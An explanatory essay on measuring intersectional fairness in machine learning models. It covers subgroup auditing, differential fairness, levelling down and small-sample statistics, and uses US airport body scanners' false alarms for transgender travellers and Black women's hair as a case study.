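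When Chen and colleagues applied the methods to both attributes at once, the results were much better. They measured the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups, without weighting by size. The best method, MAAT, combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each attribute. It reduced the gap in 98.3% of tests. Reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others, reduced it in 90%. Reject option classification did so in only 6.7%, so covering both attributes does not help with every method.

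Accuracy fell by 2.4% on average when two attributes were covered, only slightly more than the 2.1% for one attribute. The F1-score, which also takes account of how well a model detects the rarer outcome, fell by 1.7% for two attributes and 0.8% for one. The F1-score matters because a useless model can still have high accuracy. In the income dataset, 24% of people earned more than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody is 76% accurate.

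### Newer methods

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, improve the search by using mixed-integer optimization, a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as 1 if "female" is part of a group's description and 0 if it is not. Given enough time, the technique finds the best solution and proves that no better one exists. Němeček and colleagues compared their method with GerryFair, Kearns and colleagues' software, on census data from California. Searching the same kind of linear groups, their method consistently found greater unfairness, and it could do so even with a five-minute time limit. GerryFair may therefore certify a model as fair when it is not, which confirms the doubt about the original Auditor.

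The same technique can train a model. The computer finds a candidate model, searches for the group with the largest violation, adds a rule to protect that group, and repeats. One dataset had 12 protected attributes and 56 million possible conjunctions, but training needed only about ten rules on average, and no more than 47 on any dataset. The models met the fairness limit almost exactly on their training data but exceeded it on new data, mostly by less than 50%. The technique is slow on large models, so it suits small ones that people can read, which are also easier to explain to a regulator.

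*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) extends subgroup fairness to attributes such as age, which have no natural categories, and to models that predict an amount, such as an insurance premium. It uses regularisation, adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is based on distance covariance, a statistic that detects any kind of relationship between two sets of variables, including curved ones. The developer chooses how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy. The model needs protected attributes during training but not afterwards, which is useful in the EU, where insurers may not use gender to set prices.

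In one example, Lee and colleagues predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. A correction that treated ethnicity as white or non-white closed the gap between those two groups but left differences by gender and among the non-white groups. Penalising the full combination of gender and ethnicity made the average predictions similar for all subgroups. Doubling the number of records makes this method take about four times as long, compared with eight times for the closest earlier method. The penalty is a single number for the whole population, so an auditor can't use it to identify which group is worst off.

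In adversarial training, a second program called a discriminator is trained to identify a person's group from a model's predictions, while the model is trained to make that impossible. Matching the groups' predictions in this way normally requires a separate discriminator for each group, which takes a great deal of computation as attributes are added. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mathematical shortcut that needs only one discriminator, however many groups there are. The method equalises the whole spread of scores across groups, not just the average, and it outperformed earlier methods most clearly when there were many attributes and some subgroups were tiny.

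Kim and colleagues leave out subgroups that are too small to measure, but they always include the marginal groups. Otherwise, if most subgroups of disabled people were too small to include, a model could be fair to every large subgroup and still unfair to disabled people as a whole.

### Any rule can define a group

In all of this work, a group is whatever a rule of the chosen kind can pick out from the data. "Black women" is a group, and so is "communities where 0.4 times the share of Asian residents minus 0.7 times the average white income is above −0.2". The two have the same mathematical status. For Collins, by contrast, race, class and gender matter because they are parts of a structure of domination with a particular history.

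The advantage of the mathematical approach is that it can find groups nobody thought to check, such as the Asian women for whom Gemini was least accurate at face verification. It can check a group even if no court or campaign has recognized it.

The subgroups an algorithm finds may be hard to understand or use. Němeček and colleagues note that a linear rule can join parts of several subgroups, and they prefer conjunctions because these can at least be described in words. An employer that learns it rejects too many older Black women can look for the reason. If the group is defined by a weighted sum of 18 statistics, it is unclear whom to ask or what to change, and the group's members are unlikely to know that they have anything in common. Some critics go further and call the selection of groups arbitrary.

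People still decide what the search can find by choosing the attributes and the kind of rule that defines a group. Kearns and colleagues began with an example about race and gender, but the 18 protected attributes in their main experiment did not include gender, though they noted that it could have been added. Their Auditor therefore could not have found a group defined by both race and gender in that experiment.

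## Differential fairness and the problem of small groups

Kearns and colleagues' search algorithm multiplies each group's gap by the group's size, so a model can treat a very small group badly and still pass. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) proposed differential fairness, a measure without this weighting. They cite Crenshaw, Collins and the Combahee River Collective as the source of the idea.

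Foulds and colleagues derive five criteria from that literature. A fairness definition should cover several protected attributes, protect every combination of them, protect groups defined by a single attribute, such as women, protect minorities, and correct systematic differences between groups instead of building them into decisions. The last criterion is the most contested. Many fairness researchers think that if groups differ in merit or risk, fair decisions will differ too. Foulds and colleagues reply that racism, poverty and similar disadvantages often produce those differences, so equal outcomes are usually the right goal. They assume that people's potential does not differ much between groups, which we cannot test using records of past outcomes.

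### The worst ratio

A decision process is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and every pair of subgroups:

e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ (probability of the outcome in one subgroup) ÷ (probability in the other) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>

Here e is about 2.718. The value of ε (epsilon) is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, so it is zero when all subgroups have the same chances.

Suppose an employer has equal numbers of applicants from four subgroups and selects 40% of white men, 32% of white women, 30% of Black men and 16% of Black women:

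| Comparison | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four subgroups | 40% (white men) | 16% (Black women) | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| By race | 36% (white) | 23% (Black) | 1.57 | 0.45 |
| By sex | 35% (men) | 24% (women) | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| Limit under the four-fifths rule | | | 1.25 | 0.22 |

The employer fails the four-fifths rule in all three comparisons, by far the most widely across the subgroups.

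The four-fifths rule compares only rates of the favourable outcome, while differential fairness also compares rejection rates. Including rejections doesn't change the result here, because the largest ratio of rejection rates is only 84% to 60%, or 1.4. It matters when most people succeed. For example, if a lender approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the approval rates are nearly equal, but the lender refuses the second group five times as often, so ε is 1.61.

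Foulds and colleagues adapted the formula from privacy research, where it limits how much an outsider can learn about someone from a program's output. In the example, an outsider who hears that an applicant got the job can infer that the applicant is 2.5 times as likely to be a white man as a Black woman.

They also trained neural networks with a penalty for a high ε. On the COMPAS reoffending data, ε fell from 0.90 to 0.21, while accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 68.6%. The penalty worked less well on census income data, where ε for the model's actual decisions fell only from 2.12 to 1.60. An ε of 1.60 still allows one subgroup to be about five times as likely as another to get a particular prediction. The F1-score also dropped from 0.60 to 0.47. They emphasise a larger fall in ε, from 1.65 to 0.43, which they calculated from the model's predicted probabilities.

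### From subgroups to marginal groups

Foulds and colleagues proved that a process's ε across subgroups is an upper bound on its ε across groups defined by fewer of the same attributes. In the employer's case, ε for race alone or sex alone could not have exceeded 0.92.

Each marginal rate is an average of subgroup rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. The gap between two marginal rates therefore cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup rates. *Intersectional Fairness* (Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama, 2023) uses the same argument and extends it to accuracy and error rates.

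The theorem holds even when a pattern reverses between the subgroups and the total, as in this invented admissions example from Foulds and colleagues:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate within each race but at a lower rate overall, because most of them belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. This is Simpson's paradox. Across the four subgroups, ε is 1.51, compared with 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

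An auditor who uses differential fairness therefore needs to check only the full combinations of attributes. This is no longer enough when gaps are weighted by group size. On the COMPAS data, Foulds and colleagues found a larger weighted gap for gender alone (0.066) than for race and gender together (0.060), so an auditor who checked only the combinations would have missed the larger gap.

A second theorem in the paper is wrong. Foulds and colleagues define a version of their measure for cases where a legitimate factor, such as a student's choice of department, affects the outcome. This version compares subgroups only within each department. According to the theorem, if every department keeps to a given ε, so does the whole university. But if one department admits 80% of its applicants and another 20%, with no difference between the sexes, ε is zero in both. If three-quarters of the men apply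 to the first and three-quarters of the women to the second, the university admits 65% of men and 35% of women, and ε is 0.62. The averaging argument fails because the within-department measure leaves out differences in admission rates between departments. An auditor still has to decide whether the choice of department justifies the overall gap.

### Levelling down

Because differential fairness depends only on ratios, the employer could reduce ε to zero, a perfect score, by cutting every subgroup's selection rate to 16%, even though this would make no Black woman better off.

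Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down, meaning that they make one group worse off without helping another. For example, a cancer-screening model can equalise its detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve best. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such losses harm people arbitrarily and waste an opportunity to help those who are worse off. They consider several possible justifications and conclude that researchers rarely make the measurements needed to defend levelling down in practice.

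Their remedy is a minimum selection rate for every group. If the employer set a minimum of 32%, it would select 2 more Black men and 16 more Black women for every 100 applicants in each subgroup, and ε would fall to 0.22. But it would need 18 more jobs for every 400 applicants. An employer with a fixed number of jobs can select more Black women only by selecting fewer people from other subgroups. That is not levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense, because the jobs those subgroups lose go to Black women.

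*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two models. The first correctly identifies 50% of the qualified people in its worst-served group and 60% in its best-served group, while the second identifies 65% and 95%. The second model is better for both groups, yet its ε is 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the first.

They propose a score that combines the rate of the worst-off group with the inequality between the worst-off and the best-off. The published formula for the second part gives equal groups the worst possible result. Subtracting that part from one fixes this and reproduces the paper's own worked example:

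score = α × (1 − lowest rate) + (1 − α) × (1 − (1 − highest rate) ÷ (1 − lowest rate))

A lower score is better, and α (alpha) sets how much weight the worst-off group's own rate receives. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.75 when mistakes cost some groups more than others. With that value, the employer's options compare as follows:

| Policy | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Selected per 400 | ε | Combined score |
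|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 32% | 30% | 16% | 118 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Cut all to the lowest rate | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 64 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Minimum of 32% | 40% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 136 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Equal rates, same number of jobs | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 118 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Raise all to the highest rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 160 | 0 | 0.45 |

Differential fairness gives three of these policies the same perfect score, while the combined score ranks them by how many people they help. But the combined score still ranks cutting every rate to 16% above the original policy. This holds for any α below 1, because the lowest rate stays the same and the inequality disappears. Requiring a minimum rate avoids this, since cutting every rate to 16% would never meet the requirement.

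When Maheshwari and colleagues tested several popular fairness methods with their score, none did consistently better than a model trained without regard to fairness. Some methods improved their differential fairness by harming the best-off group, or both the best-off and the worst-off. A developer can easily overlook this harm because, when there are many subgroups, few people belong to either group and overall accuracy hardly changes.

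### Swapping the labels

Suppose we swap the group labels in the employer's records, so that it now selects 40% of Black women and 16% of white men. The value of ε is still 0.92. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, find this symmetry surprising in measures that claim to be about intersectionality, given the importance of the history of oppressed groups.

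The symmetry has some legal justification, because Title VII also protects white men. But it also means that ε does not show whether a model repeats an existing hierarchy or reverses it. Any measure based on the highest and lowest rates also leaves out the groups in between. Three groups with rates of 10%, 20% and 80% have the same largest gap as three with rates of 10%, 60% and 80%.

Wang and colleagues suggest also reporting how the groups rank. They trained models on Californian census data to predict who had a high income, and compared the share of high earners each model correctly identified among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Without a fairness method, the largest gap between subgroups was 13.9 percentage points. Foulds and colleagues' method reduced it to 4.7 points, but the subgroup with the most high earners in the data still ranked first in every run, and the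 subgroup with the fewest had an average rank of 3.6 out of 4. If many employers and lenders used models with the same small bias, the same people would lose out each time.

For larger numbers of groups, Wang and colleagues use a statistic called Kendall's tau to compare two rankings of the groups. The first ranks them by their success rates in the original data, and the second by how well the model identifies the successful people in each group. Tau is the number of pairs of groups in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

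In the employer example, if past success rates were also highest for white men, followed by white women, Black men and Black women, all six pairs match and tau is 1. Swapping the employer's new rates for white men and Black women leaves only one matching pair, so tau falls to (1 − 5) ÷ 6, or −0.67. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, five of six models significantly reproduced the order in the data. Kearns and colleagues' algorithm had the smallest gap, but reweighting, a simpler method, reproduced that order least.

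Tau solves only part of the problem, because it too would stay the same if someone also swapped the labels in the past data. It shows whether a model follows the order in a dataset, but a researcher needs other evidence to know that the order came from oppression.

Wang and colleagues also recommend choosing comparisons for a reason, as social scientists do, instead of automatically comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. One example, from the sociologist Leslie McCall, compares Latina domestic workers with an earlier generation of African American domestic workers. They warn that always comparing other groups with white men can make white men look like the norm.

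### Thousands of groups

All of these measures need a reliable rate for each group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a European audit might have to cover 2,592 subgroups, based on three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or regions (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12). That leaves out age, which the law also protects. An audit of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per subgroup.

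Real data is less evenly spread. A companion paper, *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018), reported that the smaller gender group in a US census dataset had 9,216 people. After the groups were also split by US or foreign nationality, the smallest had 963 people, and after race was added, it had five.

Ratios are especially sensitive to chance in such small groups. If a model selects each person with a 30% probability, there is a 17% chance that it will select nobody from a group of five. The ratio between that group and any other is then infinite, and so is ε, although the model is fair. Because ε depends on the two most extreme groups, an auditor with thousands of small groups will almost always find a large ε.

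A simple fix is to add a few imaginary people to each group. With one extra selection and one extra rejection, a group with none selected out of five becomes one with one selected out of seven, or 14%. Foulds and colleagues accept that their measure needs a reasonable amount of data for every subgroup. They intended it for two or three attributes and between 4 and 32 subgroups, where an auditor can often collect enough data.

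### Three requirements for a fairness measure

Himmelreich and colleagues set out three requirements for a measure that has to work with small groups:

- **Minimal justice:** the standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially groups with a history of discrimination. They need not get extra weight, only the same weight.
- **Consistent conceptualization:** if a measure is supposed to express an idea such as equality, it should do so for everyone, without exceptions.
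- **Incentive compatibility:** a measure should not reward a developer for collecting less data or for making predictions the developer knows to be wrong.

Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted definition tolerates larger gaps in smaller groups, so it fails on minimal justice and arguably on consistency.

Weighting by group size can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes at a threshold of 0.01. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, the gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the preprint says 0.014), and the same model fails. This calculation keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but it would fall to about 72%, making the weighted gap about 0.11, still well above the threshold.

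This objection is weaker if the auditor knows the group's true share of the population and uses that instead of its share of the sample. Himmelreich and colleagues' own experiments support this, since the weighted gap usually grew when they added data on a small group alone, but not when they enlarged the whole dataset and kept each group's share the same.

Foulds and colleagues' ratio definition does better because it holds every group to the same limit, whatever its size. If a small sample happens to exaggerate a disparity, collecting more data will improve the score, but if the sample happens to hide one, more data will make the score worse. A developer can also improve the score by deliberately rejecting qualified people, as in levelling down.

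The probabilistic definition, which Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau proposed in 2022, limits the share of people who may face more than a given amount of discrimination. If the limit is 1%, a model passes even if it treats that 1% extremely badly. Himmelreich and colleagues conclude that the definition fails on consistency, because it is meant to ensure equality but exempts some people. It also seems to fail on minimal justice, since the exempted people could all belong to one small minority.

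### The optimist's and the pessimist's tests

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests of whether a model works well enough for every group, rather than equally well. Both use a minimum standard, such as 70% accuracy. Until the data shows otherwise, the default assumption is that the model meets the standard for every group in the optimistic test, and that it fails for at least one group in the pessimistic test.

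Both use the same interval around a group's measured accuracy, *m*, where *n* is the number of people in the group:

*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n*)

If a model is right about 70% of a group of ten, the interval runs from 46% to 94%. For a group of 1,000, it runs from 68% to 72%. The optimist uses the top of the interval and would accept that the model might be 94% accurate for the smaller group. The pessimist uses the bottom and would credit it with only 46%. With a standard of 70%, the tests give these results:

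| Size of group | The optimist finds a failure if the model is right about | The pessimist is satisfied if the model is right about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or fewer | 9 or more |
| 1,000 | 675 or fewer | 724 or more |

Both tests formally meet minimal justice, since they hold every group to the same 70% standard. In practice, the optimist's test protects small groups less. A model that is right about only half of a group of ten passes the optimist's test, but it would clearly fail with the same accuracy on a group of 1,000. The court in Moore's case reasoned like an optimist when it declined to infer discrimination from two missing promotions. Under the pessimist's test, the developer has to collect more data before claiming that the model works for a small group.

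The optimist's test may therefore reward a developer for not collecting data, as Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge. They looked for this effect in 18 public datasets by gradually adding data on the groups closest to failing. Scores on both tests tended to rise, which suggests that the incentive is harmless in practice. But the evidence is weak, because they measured accuracy partly on the models' training data.

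The interval is unreliable for the smallest groups. If a model is right about every member of a group, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whether the group has ten members or one. In one dataset, it gave a lower limit of −11% for a group of one person. Statisticians have better formulas, such as the Wilson interval, which gives a lower limit of 79% for ten out of ten and 27% for one out of one.

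Running so many tests causes another problem for the optimist. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm when a group is exactly at the standard, so 2,592 such groups would produce about 130 false alarms. Himmelreich and colleagues mention the usual correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes it even harder to detect when a model is failing a small group. The pessimist does not need a correction, because a single doubtful group is enough to withhold approval, but with thousands of tiny groups hardly any model would be approved.

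### When a group is too small to test

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, developed a test that changes its method with the amount of data. It compares a group's selection rate with the rate for everyone else, based on how many people were selected and rejected inside and outside the group.

If each count is at least 30, the test divides the gap between the rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. It reports unfairness if a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time under equal treatment. If any count is below 30, the test uses a Bayesian method, which starts by assuming that all combinations of rates are equally plausible and updates that assumption with the data. It then draws many sets of rates that fit both the assumption and the counts, and calculates the gap in each. The test reports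 unfairness if the middle 95% of those gaps does not include zero.

Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many members of a group of ten a model has to reject before the test detects a disadvantage: at least six if the model rejects 30% of the population, eight if it rejects 40%, and nine if it rejects half. If a model rejects 90% of the population, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any group with fewer than 35 members. An employer that hires one applicant in ten could therefore reject all 34 applicants from a minority without the test detecting unfairness. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the smallest disparity that an audit can detect in a group of a given size the "resolution limit" of fairness.

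Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a common rule that reports unfairness whenever a gap exceeds ten percentage points. They split the COMPAS and census data at random 20 times and audited a new model each time. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the ten-point rule reported unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test produced the same result every time. In the census data, their test detected a gap below the ten-point threshold for one large group.

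This is a clear improvement for an auditor who wants to avoid false alarms. But with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The test also starts by assuming that the model is fair, as the optimist's does, so an employer who keeps few records of a minority is less likely to fail it. Ferrara and colleagues also warn that auditors could report only the measures that make a system look good, and urge them to publish every measure they test.

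### Borrowing data from related groups

An auditor can improve the estimate for a small subgroup by using information about larger groups, which is known as pooling. Foulds and colleagues do this with a Bayesian model that estimates the effects of single attributes, such as being Black or being a woman. The model adds these effects together, on a scale based on odds, to predict each subgroup's rate. It then moves the prediction towards the subgroup's observed rate, and does so more strongly when there is more data.

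In the employer's case, the rates for white men, white women and Black men would give a prediction of about 23% for Black women. If there were 5,000 Black applicants of each sex, the model's estimate for Black women would be close to the observed 16%. If there were only five Black women and the employer had selected none of them, the estimate would stay much closer to 23% than to zero.

Foulds and colleagues tested how well this works when data is scarce by estimating ε from a 1% sample of the census data and comparing the result with estimates from the full dataset. Simple counting was off by 2.1 on average, enough to misstate the worst ratio by a factor of about eight. Their pooling model was off by 0.34, a factor of about 1.4. On the COMPAS data, the pooling model reduced the error less, from 0.54 to 0.39, while a simpler Bayesian model without the adjustment for each subgroup reduced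 it to 0.21.

The method also shows how uncertain an estimate is. Foulds and colleagues used it to compare the ε of COMPAS's predictions with the ε of the defendants' actual reoffending. The difference was probably about 0.5, with a 50% chance that it lay between 0.35 and 0.65. They concluded that COMPAS very likely increased the disparities already in the data.

Pooling tends to hide harm specific to a combination of attributes, which is a particular problem for intersectionality. With little data, the model assumes that the effects of race and sex add up on the odds scale, and this assumption has the most influence on estimates for groups too small to measure on their own. If the employer's true rate for Black women is 16% but the estimate stays at 23%, ε appears to be about 0.54 instead of 0.92.

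How useful related groups are as a guide varies by task. Wang and colleagues trained models on one subgroup at a time, tested them all on Black women, and scored each by how often it ranked a person with the outcome above a person without it. For predicting income, models trained on each of the four subgroups scored 75% to 77%. For predicting public health insurance, the model trained on Black women did slightly better than the others, but one trained on a mixture of white women and Black men did almost as well.

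For predicting who has a long commute, the model trained on Black women scored 67%, while those trained on Black men, white women and white men scored 64%, 63% and 59% respectively. Even training on the best mixture of Black men and white women did not match training on Black women. Wang and colleagues call these results somewhat noisy, but the results suggest that some patterns among Black women cannot be learned from groups that share only their race or only their gender. An auditor can discover this only by collecting enough data on Black women to check.

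## Airport body scanners and people the categories leave out

Kearns and colleagues' Auditor could not find groups defined by gender in the crime data because it was given no gender attribute. Airport body scanners in the United States used gender, but their categories left out some passengers.

### Flagged under either button

*Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (Costanza-Chock, 2018) describes how Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar at MIT who is transgender and nonbinary, went through security at Detroit's main airport in June 2017. The scanner checks for objects under a passenger's clothes and marks anything suspicious on an outline of a body. At that time, an officer had to select "male" or "female", and the software then compared the passenger's shape with a statistical norm for that gender. If the officer chose "male", Costanza-Chock's breasts set off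 an alarm, and if the officer chose "female", their groin did.

That day the screen highlighted the groin. The next step was a search by an officer of the passenger's own gender, which again allowed only two answers. A male officer announced that he would do it, but a female colleague asked what Costanza-Chock preferred and did the search herself. "Neither" would have been the honest answer. Costanza-Chock adds that a white US citizen with a post at MIT need not fear that an alarm will end in detention or deportation, as some other passengers must. (Kong has since used the case in criticising subgroup fairness.)

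Costanza-Chock inferred how the software works from the button and the alarms. The manufacturer, L3 Technologies, has declined to discuss its machines with journalists, but Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers gave a similar description to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In November 2022, GAO's *Aviation Security* reported that officers pressed a blue or pink button based on how a passenger looked. Lead officers at one airport said that anything that differed from the standard algorithm would set off an alarm. In all 12 of GAO's discussion groups, officers had seen frequent alarms for transgender passengers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair.

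### Black women's hair

Officers did not enter a passenger's race, yet Black women had complained for years about searches of their hair. In 2019 ProPublica reported that the scanners were prone to false alarms for braids, twists and natural Afros. The TSA had already asked manufacturers for better ways to screen hair in compliance with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

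ProPublica heard from 720 travellers about hair searches, including 311 who identified as Black only and 313 as white only. These travellers chose to reply, so the counts do not measure how often the scanner flags each group. One white woman said officers searched her hair when she left it curly but never when she had straightened it. This suggests that the scanner reacts to the volume and texture of hair, which differ on average between racial groups.

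Some searches had nothing to do with the scanner. Jazzmen Knoderer, whose hair officers searched on three trips in a row, said she had not gone through a scanner or metal detector first. TSA officers are also allowed to search hair they cannot clear by eye, and a civil liberties lawyer told ProPublica that this discretion leaves room for profiling. An auditor would therefore need to know a passenger's hair type to explain the alarms, and her race as the officer perceived it to investigate the other searches.

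Janai Nelson of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told Congress in 2019 that the burden of hair searches fell on Black women, including those who are transgender, disabled or Muslim. A Black transgender woman could set off separate alarms for her hair and her groin, for unrelated reasons.

### What the agency changed

In June 2022, TSA clarified that officers could rescan a passenger using the other gender button if the passenger said the first choice was wrong. A year later, it finished installing new software at about 340 airports, with a single "scan" button for everybody. TSA says the change halved the false alarm rate. According to GAO, 27% of passengers at about 20 airports had a pat-down in May and June 2023, compared with 52% in fiscal year 2022.

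That is a large improvement for passengers in general, but neither figure is broken down by group. An early trial at two airports found more groin searches with the new software. TSA officials said they had fixed this and that later tests found no statistically significant increase.

The new software still flagged a transgender woman on four of her next six flights, she wrote in Defector's *The TSA Has Thwarted My Anti-Groping Strategy*. Under the old system, officers had always pressed the button for women when scanning her, but her body did not fit the norm for that setting. She had learned to ask for a second scan as a man, which usually led to a quick check of her shoulders instead of a groin search. The new software has no gender button, so she lost that option. One traveller's flights cannot establish a rate, but they show that a scanner can still flag some bodies as suspicious without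 a gender setting.

The rest of the screening process has meanwhile become more rigid about gender. The TSA used to let passengers ask for an officer of the gender they identified with. In February 2025, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two unchangeable sexes, the TSA barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, pat-downs now depend on the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer. The order defines sex at conception, by reproductive cells. Officers can't observe this at a checkpoint, so in practice they still have to go by appearance or documents.

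Since July 2025, airlines have also had to send the border agency an M or an F for every international traveller whose details they report, even if the passport has another marker, according to the law firm summary *New CBP Rule Changes How Airlines Report Passenger Gender Information*. The Transgender Law Center's *Traveling While Trans* (2026) notes that passports marked X remain valid. A traveller can therefore show an X at the airport while the government's passenger data has an M or an F.

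### Why a subgroup test finds nothing

Suppose 10,000 passengers, none carrying anything dangerous, go through the old scanner. It gives a false alarm for 10% of those whose bodies fit one of its two norms. Another 100 fit neither norm, and it flags 90 of them. Officers press "male" for half of these 100 and "female" for the other half.

| Passengers | Number | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
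| Recorded as male | 5,000 | 540 | 10.8% |
| Recorded as female | 5,000 | 540 | 10.8% |
| **Not in the data:** fit neither norm | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| **Not in the data:** fit a norm | 9,900 | 990 | 10% |

An auditor who has only the first two rows finds equal rates. Adding race would not help if the 100 people were spread evenly across racial groups, because every combination of race and gender would also have a rate of 10.8%. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. When groups are small, by contrast, the auditor knows which rate to calculate but has too few people to estimate it reliably.

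A search for affected groups that is not limited to protected attributes might do better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method can use any recorded information, so it could in principle find passengers with a history of false groin alarms. But in 2022 the TSA did not collect the number or location of alarms across all airports, or the characteristics of the people it searched. Even with the missing data, the scanner might still pass Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted test, because the 100 people are only 1% of passengers.

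### Absent, imposed and merged categories

Neither button on the scanner described Costanza-Chock's gender. Adding a "nonbinary" option to the records would let an auditor compare nonbinary passengers with others. But it would not show what happened to the woman who wrote for Defector, because she would still be recorded as female, along with women whom the scanner rarely stops.

Even when a category is present, someone else may have imposed it. The officer chose the button, just as the annotators in Gender Shades judged each parliamentarian's gender from names and photographs. If an officer pressed blue for a woman and the scanner flagged her chest, the data would show a false alarm for a man, which would raise the false-alarm rate for men and hide a harm to women. The airline rule has a similar effect on travellers with an X passport, because the airline must replace their official description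 of themselves.

A category can also merge people with different histories. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness research usually treats race as a fixed attribute, like a date of birth. They draw on critical race theory and sociology to describe race as a product of institutions and relationships. Governments drew up racial categories for their own purposes and have often revised them. A researcher who takes a race column as given and equalises rates across its values can overlook the processes that made those groups unequal.

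A Sikh Coalition representative told Congress that turbans almost always trigger the body scanners at US airports, and that this feeds a stereotype of Sikhs, Muslims, Arabs and Hindus as threats. The 1997 federal standards classified Americans of Middle Eastern or North African descent as white and those of Indian descent as Asian. An auditor using these categories would average Arab passengers with other white passengers, and Sikhs of Indian descent with passengers of Chinese or Filipino descent. The government added a Middle Eastern and North African category in 2024, but this would not separate Sikhs from other people of Indian descent.

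This objection can be raised against any set of categories, because any category can be divided further. Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to decide which aspect of race matters to the question and to justify the measure they choose. They do not conclude that researchers should stop using racial categories.

### Matching the measure to the question

Hanna and colleagues use a distinction from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who separates the race people identify with from the box they tick on a form, the race others take them to be, and physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person. Gender has a similar range of measures, and each has its uses:

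| Measure | Suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description from a fixed list | Comparing outcomes across groups that the law or the census recognises | Leaves out or merges people the list does not fit |
| Self-description in the person's own words | Finding categories that the list lacks | Someone has to code the answers, and many groups will be tiny |
| Appearance as judged by an observer | Studying how officers treat people they do not know | Can be wrong about who people are, and observers may disagree |
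| A physical feature, such as hair texture or skin type | Finding out why a machine fails | Does not show which social groups bear the harm |
| Several measures for each person | Finding people whose identity, records and appearance do not match | Takes more questions and reveals more about each person |

For the hair alarms, an auditor would want hair type, which could identify the fault, and self-described race, which would show whether most of the people affected are Black women. For Knoderer's searches, the observer's judgement is a better measure than self-description, because an officer who profiles people acts on what he sees.

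To identify transgender passengers, survey researchers commonly ask two questions, one about the sex recorded at birth and one about current gender. If a woman answers "male" to the first and "female" to the second, analysts can identify her as transgender and still count her as a woman. The second question needs an option for nonbinary people, and the two questions may not be enough to identify intersex people.

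In October 2025 the TSA changed its rules on background checks for airport staff to allow an applicant's sex to be entered as "U" in some cases, according to AAAE's *Security Policy Alert* (2025). The code is for applicants whose documents do not identify their sex, so an auditor who read it as "nonbinary" would be mistaking missing information for a gender category.

### The dispute over collecting the data

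GAO recommended that the TSA collect more data on whom it searches and assess whether its practices comply with its own ban on discrimination. TSA officials had attributed the lack of data to limited resources and concerns about privacy and reliability. The department agreed to the recommendations, and in 2023 the agency began recording why passengers needed extra screening and whether they wore a head covering or used a wheelchair. But as of October 2023 it had not finished the assessment.

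The privacy concern is serious because asking passengers about their sex at birth would reveal to a security agency which of them are transgender. TSA staff told GAO that transgender passengers may avoid TSA's assistance service because they do not want to attract attention.

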